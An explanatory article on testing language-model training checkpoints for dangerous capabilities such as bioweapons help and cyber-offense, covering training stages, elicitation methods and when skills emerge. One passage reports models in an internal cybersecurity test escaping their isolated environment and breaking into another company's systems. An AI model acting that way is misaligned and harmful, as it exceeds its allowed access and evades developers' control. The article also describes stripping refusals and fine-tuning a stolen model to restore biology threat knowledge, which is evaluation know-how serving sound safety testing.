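# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities during training, before post-training

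## What is a training checkpoint, and why test one before training ends?

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts little by little over weeks or months of training. A checkpoint is a copy of those numbers saved partway through training. Developers save checkpoints so they can resume a run that crashes and check how training is going. Each checkpoint is also a working model, so someone can test it for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, before the finished product exists. Researchers proposed such tests in 2023 to give developers and regulators early warning. How much warning the tests can give depends on what happens to the model between the checkpoint and the release.

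### One model from start to finish

Companies that publish their models' parameters usually publish only the final copy. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, also released the data, the code and all the intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models, which come in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Both sizes are small compared with the leading commercial models, but they went through a common sequence of training stages.

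Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model starts with random parameters and processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. The smaller Olmo 3 model went through about 1.4 million of these steps at roughly 4 million tokens a step, for a total of 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses copies of the model saved throughout pretraining, from step 0, before any training, to step 1,413,814, when pretraining ended.

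The next stage, mid-training, is short and uses selected data, usually while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining volume, with a large share of math, code and question answering. For the larger model, the team ran this stage twice in parallel and carried forward a merged copy rather than a snapshot of either run. Another short stage, on long documents, raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000.

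Post-training then turns the raw model into something that people can use. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers, this had several parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples, many of which include long written reasoning. In direct preference optimization, the training program pushes it toward the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts math, coding and other problems, and successful attempts earn a reward that makes similar attempts more likely. The developers published a copy after each part, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such copies to follow changes through post-training step by step. The order varies between developers. The makers of Apertus, another open model, put reinforcement learning before preference optimization, and the Allen Institute also trained a line called RL-Zero that goes straight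 from the raw model to reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Material | Time for the 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of general text and code | About 44.5 days |
| Mid-training stage | 100 billion selected tokens in each of two runs | About 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long documents | About 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples | About 2 days |
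| Preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse answers | 18 hours per set of runs, over several days |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems the model attempts itself | About 5 days, then 21 more for Olmo 3.1 |

On this schedule, a reviewer who received the raw model the day it was ready would have had about nine days before the first Think model was finished, and at least thirty before the stronger Olmo 3.1 version was. The lead time, meaning the time between a warning and the moment when the capability could do harm in internal use or after release, would have been shorter, because running the tests takes time.

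People use "mid-training" both for the short stage after pretraining and for any moment partway through a run. From here on, "mid-training stage" means only that short stage, and "partway" means any other point in the run. Models from the two can score very differently. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for OLMo 2, the previous generation, on a harmless test of how-to instructions. A copy of the 7-billion-parameter model from three-fifths of the way through pretraining scored 8.39, and the last pretraining copy scored 10.43. The score rose to 22.29 after the mid-training stage and 27.36 after post-training. A claim about a "mid-training checkpoint" could therefore refer to the copy that scored 8.39 or the one that scored 22.29.

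### What the tests are meant to find

A base model is a model that has had no post-training. In practice, the distinction between base and post-trained models is a little blurred. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the mid-training data for Olmo 3 Base, so the model had already been trained on plenty of both when post-training began.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyber-offense, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is the ability to escape a developer's systems and run copies elsewhere. The paper concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

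A high test score alone does not establish a danger of that kind. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The guide cites a biology study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Any test cheap enough to repeat during a training run will probably measure written work, as the first study did, rather than laboratory work.

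Capability is what a model can do, as distinct from propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that helps a criminal because it follows instructions has a dangerous capability but no unusual propensity. The distinction matters for checkpoints because post-training deliberately changes propensities. A finished model may refuse to discuss a pathogen that its base model would describe, but the refusal alone does not show that the model has lost the knowledge.

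To measure a capability, testers have to get the model to demonstrate it. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, sampling and extra training they use to get the model's best performance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists several such techniques: fine-tuning on examples of the task, asking the model to think step by step, connecting it to a calculator or search engine, and having another model search for better prompts. Under-elicitation means drawing out less than the model can do, which makes the score too low.

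Scores matter for policy mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues sketched an early version that put a model in the top risk category if it could design new pandemic pathogens and order their manufacture on its own. Under their proposal, the developer should not release such a model, should guard it against theft and should consider deleting it.

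### The number that developers watch

During pretraining, developers also track a measure that involves no dangerous tasks at all. Pretraining loss is the average error of the model's text predictions. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, writes it as the average "surprisal" per token, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. With natural logarithms the formula is:

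L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum running from t = 1 to T

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave token xₜ based on the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, the same as if every token were picked at random from four equally likely options.

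Companies rarely publish perplexity figures. Pachocki (2026) gave OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If those are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. They look low partly because, as Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI measured its models on a fixed dataset from its own codebase, which it had held out of training, and code tends to be more predictable than prose.

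The measure also depends on how a company cuts text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token without making its models any better. This problem disappears within one training run on one dataset, which is where loss is most useful for assessing checkpoints.

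### The case for testing partway

Shevlane and colleagues treated training as the first point at which a developer could stop a dangerous model. They proposed that developers test earlier and smaller models before the run to try to forecast the large model's results, then repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. Sufficiently worrying results would justify delaying a planned run or pausing one already under way. The developer could then study the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. To make pauses less disruptive, they advised developers to line up other work for the idle computers and to avoid promising customers or investors that a given model will come out on a given date. In a mature system, they added, a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

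The same paper also argues that tests at the end of a long development process will probably reveal little about the base model, especially if the developer has fine-tuned the finished model for safety. Anyone who obtained the base model would have its abilities without the refusals added by fine-tuning.

Anderljung and colleagues, writing about AI regulation, recommended testing for dangerous capabilities both during training and immediately after it. They explained in a footnote that training a leading model can take several months and that companies commonly save a checkpoint partway through to check progress, so it "may be sensible" to require an assessment at that point. They were concerned that a dangerous capability might emerge partway through training and then spread or grow stronger before anyone had looked for it.

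This reasoning assumes that a model can do harm before its release. The same paper notes that thieves can steal an unreleased model, and that companies often use new models internally or show them to paid testers before releasing them. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

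In a survey of 51 experts cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 93% thought companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Both papers are proposals from 2023, and company policies and laws have changed since. Neither reports an experiment on a checkpoint. They explain why early warning would be useful but leave open whether testing a checkpoint can provide it.

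### Where the idea may fail

A positive result is fairly easy to interpret, because a checkpoint that can do something dangerous is already a dangerous model, whatever later training does to it. A negative result is much harder to interpret, because people are tempted to draw conclusions from it about the finished model, which nobody has tested yet, and those conclusions can be wrong for several reasons.

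Later training may unlock abilities that the checkpoint does not show. The 2023 papers treat post-training largely as a safety measure that teaches a model to refuse risky requests. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and pretraining loss does not measure these abilities. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues report 43.8 for the larger Olmo 3 base model and 96.2 for Olmo 3.1 Think. They used different test suites for the two models, so the gap, though very large, is only indicative. Post-training can also lower scores. On the how-to test, the smallest OLMo 2 model fell from 6.39 to 5.96.

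Some skills may also appear late in training. Anderljung and colleagues observed that overall performance, as measured by loss, tends to improve smoothly, while particular abilities such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi can improve quite suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are, and most of the evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes, which does not directly show that a skill can appear in the last weeks of a single run. If that does happen, a clean test result from halfway through the run would be weak evidence about the model at the end.

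The remaining worry is that the test itself is too weak to reveal an ability the model already has. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps improved its performance significantly. The usual tests had missed this ability. Such misses may be especially likely with early checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues note that models with little training often score no better than chance on math, code and multiple-choice questions. They learned more by measuring how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, which can rise well before the model starts to produce that answer.

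## How can a model be tested before it has learned to follow instructions?

A base model continues text. Given the question "How does a virus enter a cell?", it may answer or it may produce more exam questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists.

Base models do worse on long tasks. To test a finished model as an agent, testers use a scaffold, a program that gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The scaffold expects every command in an exact format, which a base model has had little or no practice using. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs where a fix counts if it passes the task's tests. Five of the six fixed none of the bugs, while the finished versions of those five score between 38.8% and 80.6%.

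Yu and colleagues attribute the zeros to the models' inability to operate the scaffold, so the zeros are weak evidence of whether the models can fix bugs. Testers have six main ways around this problem, from cheapest to most expensive: read off the probability of an answer, put solved examples in the prompt, take many attempts, sample more carefully, fine-tune a copy, or finish training a copy early and test it as an agent. Researchers have tried most of these methods on harmless math and programming tasks, but the methods work the same way on dangerous ones.

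### Reading off the probability of an answer

The test that needs the least compute doesn't require the model to generate any text. The tester gives the model a question with four options, and a program compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer. Each question needs only one pass through the model, so a developer can repeat the test on many checkpoints.

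WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself, has about 1,270 questions of this kind. A model that guesses will score 25% on average, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,270) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

A guessing model will score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 19 times in 20, so a score of 26% is no evidence of knowledge. If a developer tests 40 checkpoints that are all guessing, about one of them should score above 27.4% by luck. Comparing two checkpoints adds noise. Near 50%, each score has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2 points, or somewhat less if both models tend to miss the same questions.

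Scores also vary from one checkpoint to the next for reasons unrelated to the number of questions. Ettinger and colleagues measured this variation by scoring the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter training run. They dropped some yes-or-no tests because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no.

A score well above chance can still mislead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. Their own 6.9-billion-parameter model scored about 50% after training, only four points better. They therefore built two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions, and a program scores the text of each answer separately, with a correction for length,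 so the model cannot compare the options.

Some benchmarks also contain mistakes. *APTBench* (2025) was the first benchmark built to measure how good an agent a base model might become. It partly uses multiple-choice questions taken from agents' work. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of its software questions and judged 43% of them invalid. In one question, two options had identical wording, but only one counted as correct.

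For very weak models, Ettinger and colleagues express the probability of the correct answer in bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by the answer's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare answers of different lengths and models that split text into tokens differently. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly suggests tracking perplexity on scientific or technical text during training.

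Yu and colleagues applied this measure to long tasks. They replayed runs in which a finished model had fixed a bug and located the first code change after which the tests passed, which they call the decisive step. They then gave a base model everything before that step as the prompt and measured how much probability it assigned to the step. The base model never has to operate the tools. But a high probability for another model's solution does not show that the base model would have found a solution itself, and a single wrong character can ruin a fix while barely changing its probability. The method also needs a successful run to start from, so it cannot test for a dangerous task that no available model has completed.

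Scoring probabilities therefore mainly tests knowledge. It gives only indirect evidence about tool use and about reasoning, which usually takes several written steps.

### Showing the model solved examples

A base model continues patterns, so a tester can get it to answer questions with little more than a longer prompt. The prompt contains several questions, each followed by its answer, and ends with the test question, so that an answer is the natural continuation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on OLMo 2, describes standard prompts of this type, and O'Brien and colleagues used 16 solved questions to draw more biology knowledge out of their models. If the examples include working, the model will tend to write out its own working too, so the prompt tests short reasoning as well as knowledge.

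The same idea works for agents to some extent. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat the record of an agent's work as a document for the base model to continue. The document begins with the task and the first three steps of a finished model's attempt, each with a thought, a command and the computer's output. The base model writes the next thought and command, then the scaffold runs the command and adds the real output to the document. This repeats for up to 30 steps. If the model repeats itself or submits without changing anything, it gets one short hint.

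All six base models tested with this method fixed some bugs. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B, was the only model to score above zero in the Nvidia test, where it scored 20.2%. It fixed 34.2% of bugs per attempt with this method, though the two teams did not use identical scaffolds.

Qin and colleagues compared ways of laying out the document on a sample of 100 bugs and found that the layout made a large difference. When they wrote everything in JSON, a strict data format that many programs use, Qwen3.5-35B fixed 4% of the bugs. It fixed 33% when they used headings and simple tags, which look more like ordinary web pages and computer logs. A tester who had tried only JSON would have missed most of what the model could do. Without the opening steps, the score fell from 33% to 24%.

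Examples can also reveal too much of the solution. When Qin and colleagues tried openings longer than three steps, some contained parts of the correct fix. Even three steps may lead the model to the right file. For a dangerous task, a tester would have to check that the opening did not include the part that makes the task hard.

Running the whole task produces transcripts that show where the model fails. In one of the team's own training runs, the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97% between the first and second stages, but the model still fixed only 10% of the bugs at the end of the second stage. By then it could use the tools, so something else was limiting its performance.

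### Taking many attempts

A model that usually fails may sometimes succeed, and more attempts give it more chances. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Testers do not know p, so they make n attempts, count the number c that succeed, and estimate

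pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 16 attempts and one success, the estimate for pass@8 is 50%, because half of all possible sets of eight attempts include the successful one. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

The 63% in the first example applies to a single task. A model that averages 1% on a whole benchmark might instead solve one task in a hundred every time and never solve the others. Its pass@100 would then also be 1%. Real results usually fall in between. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, the older Qwen3-30B base model fixed 7.4% of bugs per attempt. Eight attempts fixed 24% of the bugs, compared with the roughly 46% expected if every bug had been equally hard.

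Pass@k is a better measure of danger when successes are easy to recognize. An attacker looking for a way into a computer system can try a hundred times and see at once which attempt worked, so a 1% success rate may be dangerous. Someone with a hundred candidate protocols for growing a pathogen would need expertise and laboratory work to find the one that works, and a person who could do that might not need the model. Pass@k is useless on multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses among four options will include the right one 90% of the time.

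Giving a model many attempts at each task is most informative for short reasoning problems, and for agentic tasks once the model can use the scaffold at all. The number of runs grows in proportion to k, the number of attempts per task. Qin and colleagues needed 4,000 agent runs per model to make eight attempts at each of 500 bugs.

Yu and colleagues combined repeated attempts with their replayed runs by having the base model take over just before the decisive step and giving it up to 32 tries to finish the task. Nemotron-3-Super, one of the models that had fixed nothing when starting from the beginning, succeeded on 34.6% of tasks from a different benchmark this way. Such a score overstates what the model could do alone, because a stronger model has already explored the code and narrowed down the problem.

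Technical faults in the test setup can also produce false failures. When Yu and colleagues sent too many requests to a shared server, some responses came back empty, and the software recorded them as failed attempts. One model scored zero while the server was overloaded and 0.347 when they ran it again. Evaluators might not have noticed the error on a checkpoint, where low scores are normal.

### Sampling more carefully

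Normally a program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature shifts the choice toward more likely tokens, and greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead proposed power sampling, which favors answers that are likely as a whole. It aims to produce each complete text x with a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the text's probability under the base model and α is usually 4. When α is 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

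Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature. Suppose one opening leads to a single continuation with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three continuations with 20% each. With α = 2, low temperature squares each opening's total probability, so it favors the second, 0.36 to 0.16. Power sampling squares the probability of each whole text, then adds the squares for each opening, so it favors the first, 0.16 to 0.12. In a math problem, the second opening might be a step that looks promising but leads to no particularly convincing solution.

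No program could list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting. Their program, which has no access to the correct answer, writes a block of 192 tokens, returns to a random point and writes a new version from there. It then chooses between the old and new versions using a rule that favors more likely text. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next block.

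Ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in math, solved 49.6% of the 500 problems in MATH500. Power sampling solved 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the model reached after reinforcement learning. Low temperature alone, which takes less compute, achieved most of that gain, solving 69.0%. Karan and Du also reported gains on programming and science questions, but one of their three models had already had post-training, so its results are weak evidence about base models.

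*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later retested power sampling on three newer base models, with less encouraging results. The method scored only 2 to 4 points higher than sampling at a fairly low temperature on the same 500 problems, and it did not consistently beat greedy decoding on harder problems from AIME, an American high school competition. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Zhang and colleagues capped responses at 8,192 tokens, so a longer limit might have helped. But a method that works mainly on easier problems could miss the abilities that most worry a safety tester.

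Power sampling also takes more compute than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens for answers averaging 679 tokens, and with the same settings, doubling the answer's length doubles that multiplier. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) avoids some of this extra generation by rewriting only where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain. Power sampling is a method for short reasoning, and its value for agents that work over many steps has yet to be shown.

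Zhang and colleagues got a larger gain on AIME with a much simpler method. Forcing Qwen3-4B's base model to start with the word "Alright" raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%. They knew which word to use because the version trained by reinforcement learning always began that way. A tester with a new checkpoint has no finished version to copy from, but might find a hint in the developer's previous model.

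### Fine-tuning a copy

The methods described so far do not change the model's parameters. A tester who can change them can copy the checkpoint and briefly train the copy, either to follow instructions or on the dangerous subject itself.

A base model that scores zero on a test can score high after instruction training. Yu and colleagues gave three base models the same fine-tuning, 1,000 steps on 16.8 billion tokens. Nemotron-3-Super fixed none of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified before the fine-tuning and 53.1% afterward. The smaller Nemotron-3-Nano went from zero to 28.5%. These scores were still 7 to 10 points below those of the developers' finished models.

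Qin and colleagues trained four models on a smaller set of 70,000 examples. The two weakest rose from about 7% to about 19%, while the two strongest, which had already done well with prompting alone, gained only about 3 points. The scores don't show whether the weaker models gained more because prompting had revealed less of their ability or because the examples taught them more.

Evaluators can run nearly any test designed for a finished model on a copy that follows instructions. This includes experiments in which novices attempt a task with and without the copy's help. Such experiments would make little sense with a model that might respond to a question by generating more questions.

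The training examples should not teach the copy to refuse, since refusals would hide what it can do. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend testing a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request it can fulfill. They found that companies' descriptions of such models were often vague. For example, Meta reported some cybersecurity tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

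A tougher test first trains the model on the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, to imitate an attacker who has obtained a model and wants to restore knowledge that its developer kept out or suppressed. The training took about 17 hours on two GPUs. For a stolen checkpoint, the score after such training is a fair estimate of the capability the thief would have.

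A model's score after further training is a poor guide to what the checkpoint knew beforehand, because the training can teach new facts. If the score jumps after a few examples, the ability was probably already there, but if it rises slowly over hundreds of millions of tokens of biology text, the model may have learned the material during this training. Testers can get some idea of which happened by running the same training on an earlier checkpoint and by asking questions that the training text does not answer.

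### Finishing a copy early

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is also handicapped by a learning rate that is still high. Olmo 3's learning rate falls along a smooth curve to about a tenth of its peak, so halfway through it is still about half the peak, and each step still changes the parameters considerably. OLMo 2 improved during its mid-training stage, when its how-to score doubled. Part of that improvement may have come from the falling learning rate, and part from better data.

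A developer can test a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions by branching off a copy and finishing its training early while the main run continues. The copy goes through its own mid-training, during which the learning rate falls, followed by training on long documents and light post-training. Testers then run it as an agent with the best tools and prompts they have. This method comes closest to testing the model the company would have if it stopped pretraining today.

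The data in the finishing stage matter a lot. In the training run Qin and colleagues followed, the model fixed 10.2% of bugs after a stage in which the learning rate fell but the data contained no examples of agents at work. After the next stage, which added such examples and longer documents, it fixed 27.3%. A branch without these additions would probably have made the checkpoint look much weaker as an agent than it could easily become.

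Developers already fine-tune base models and then test them to choose their training data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compares models from different mid-training recipes by fine-tuning each on 33 billion tokens for a quick result, or 100 billion for a more reliable one, and then testing them as agents. The project also tried measures that needed less compute on the base models, including the probability of the decisive step, but these did not correlate closely enough with the later results to guide its choices.

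That reliability takes a lot of compute. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. The biology fine-tuning above took 34 GPU-hours, on a model about a fifth of the size. Trying only one learning rate would take a quarter of the compute. At Olmo 3's pace, the mid-training stage, the training on long documents and the fine-tuning would take four or five days. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a detailed assessment of a model near a threshold of concern then takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The results would arrive one to three weeks after the developer saved the checkpoint, and the main run would have continued in the meantime.

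An early-finished copy may be weaker than the eventual product because it has missed the rest of pretraining and most of the reinforcement learning that a commercial model goes through. But it may also have learned skills from its finishing data that the original checkpoint lacked. A dangerous result shows that the company is a few days of training away from a dangerous model, which is reason enough to act, even if it doesn't show that the checkpoint itself was dangerous.

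The cheap methods are good enough to track knowledge throughout a run, while a serious test of long agentic tasks requires changing the model.

| Method | Knowledge | Short reasoning | Long agentic tasks | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an answer | Good, if guessing tricks do not work | Weak | Single steps of a recorded run | One pass per question or answer |
| Solved examples | Good | Good | Partial, and sensitive to format | A longer prompt |
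| Many attempts | Little use | Good, if answers are easy to check | Partial, together with examples | k times one attempt |
| Power sampling | Some gain on science questions | Good on easier problems, doubtful on hard ones | Not shown | About 9 times the tokens, more for long answers |
| Fine-tuned copy | Good, but may add knowledge | Good | Good | From tens of GPU-hours to thousands |
| Copy finished early | Good, but may add knowledge | Good | Best available | Days on hundreds of GPUs |

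## When do skills appear during pretraining, and which come late?

To study when skills appear, researchers need models whose developers publish checkpoints, and few developers do. One of the most widely used series is Pythia, which the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023. Its models are weak by today's standards. According to *Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Ai2 released Olmicro, its newest series, on November 30, 2026. The series has five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training and the extension to long documents. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* offers checkpoints from the same three stages of a larger model.

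Even the smallest Olmicro model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance and solves some math and coding problems. Better data and methods now let much smaller models learn many skills, so the number of tokens Pythia needed to learn a skill is a poor guide to how many a new model will need. The order in which skills appear has been a more reliable guide. None of the studies below tested anything dangerous, but they show which kinds of skill a tester should expect early in a run and which late.

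### From copying to combining

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to follow very large models through training in detail. It used checkpoints of OPT, a family of models from Meta, in six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. For each token in a sample of ordinary text, Xia and colleagues tracked the perplexity of the model's prediction across checkpoints, then sorted the predictions into those that had stopped changing, those still improving and those getting worse. The predictions that settled first were mostly of prepositions, articles and punctuation marks. Predictions that had settled in a small model a tenth of the way through training had also settled in the larger ones, while many that had settled in the largest model were still improving in the smaller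 ones.

When Xia and colleagues plotted these curves against overall perplexity instead of computing power, the curves for different model sizes largely overlapped. A large model early in training made much the same predictions as a small model with the same perplexity late in training. Perplexity also predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, regardless of model size. They concluded that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order, and that large models get further. The evidence comes from one model family trained on one dataset, and about 40% of the predictions fit none of the three categories.

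In another experiment, they generated text to which the smallest model assigned high probability and a much larger one assigned low probability. The text was grammatical but slightly wrong, as in "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great." All the models got better at predicting such text at first. Later, the larger ones assigned it lower probability, while the smallest model's predictions stayed about the same. Models seem to learn fluent grammar well before they learn what makes sense.

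Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether the order also holds across model families. They wrote 91 small tasks, of which 53 involve one simple operation, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's currency. The other 38 combine simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They ran the tasks on about 20 checkpoints per model, all from the first trillion tokens of training, and noted when each model first got 80% of the answers right on each task. The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and included Pythia, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

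Models learned to copy text first, and soon after to make simple changes to letters and pick facts out of a passage. Logic and basic knowledge of the world came next, followed by multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned these skills averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the smallest Pythia model and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

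The agreement depends partly on the method. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, which probably raises the correlation. When Liu and colleagues instead measured how soon each model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. The fixed standard makes more sense for safety testing, which is concerned with whether a model can do the task.

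Combined tasks usually came after their component skills, but in 22 of 76 cases the combined task passed the 80% mark before at least one of its components did. A tester who waits for every component skill to appear before testing for the dangerous combined task will therefore sometimes be late.

Changes inside the models are consistent with this pattern. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared the internal features of small Pythia and OLMo models at several points in pretraining. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something particular in the text. Many of the early features responded to single words or word endings, while more of the later ones responded to abstract grammar such as noun phrases. Some simple features, including one that detects line breaks, lasted throughout.

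Scores tend to rise quickly at first and then slow down. On the how-to test in *How2Everything*, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose from 0.09 at about 1% of pretraining to 7.10 at 20%, and gained another 3.33 points over the remaining 80%. Mid-training then doubled the score in about 50 billion tokens, a much larger gain than a developer would have predicted by extending the pretraining curve.

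### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for a model with a billion parameters. Reasoning models also check their work and go back when they find a mistake. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, attributed this behavior to reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for it much earlier, during pretraining, in 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

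The company started with existing questions on math, code, logic and trivia. For most of them, it had another model write a solution with a small mistake that led to a wrong answer. It then gave the checkpoint the question and the faulty solution, added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. It tested 40 checkpoints on six sets of questions, and in 231 of the 240 combinations the checkpoint reached the right answer at least once.

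That is a low bar, since one of the math sets has more than 9,000 questions. Better evidence is that accuracy rose with the logarithm of training compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. Essential AI counted every right answer as a form of reflection, even when the model never mentioned the mistake, so some models may have ignored the faulty solution and solved the problem themselves. But a separate program that counted only open acknowledgments of a mistake also found more of them in later checkpoints. Compared with human judgments, this program missed 24% to 39% of real acknowledgments and rarely flagged a false one.

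To find out what the word "Wait," contributed, the company also tried adding nothing and adding "Wait, I made a mistake". On the math questions, the results fit a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is the share of responses in which the model openly acknowledges a mistake. B is its accuracy when the prompt says there is one, and A is its accuracy without any added words, counting only right answers that don't mention a mistake. A model that noticed the mistake on its own did about as well as one that had been told about it. Later checkpoints noticed mistakes more often, which explains part of their improvement.

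Models had more trouble correcting their own mistakes. For this test, Essential AI kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly. Models corrected at least one mistake in 154 of the 240 combinations. More training made models much more likely to mention a mistake, but it had a weaker effect on whether they fixed it, and that effect varied between subjects. On one coding task, models pointed out their errors well before they could correct them.

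Self-correction is easy to miss without a prompt, because a model can have the ability for a long time and still almost never use it spontaneously. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that pretrained models solving MATH500 problems spontaneously reflected on their own work in about 0.6% of cases. A tester who reads a checkpoint's ordinary answers would see almost no self-correction, but may see a good deal after adding a single word.

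### Do skills appear suddenly?

If skills can appear suddenly, a model may gain one between two tests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects many tests on which scores stayed near chance across a range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the jumps are real. On three tasks that require a written answer, models trained with up to 10²² operations got nearly everything wrong, but the probability they assigned to the right answers rose steadily with model size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring creates most of the jumps. If an answer counts only when every digit is correct, a model that steadily gets more digits right will score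 zero for a long time and then improve very fast. With partial credit, the jump often becomes a smooth curve.

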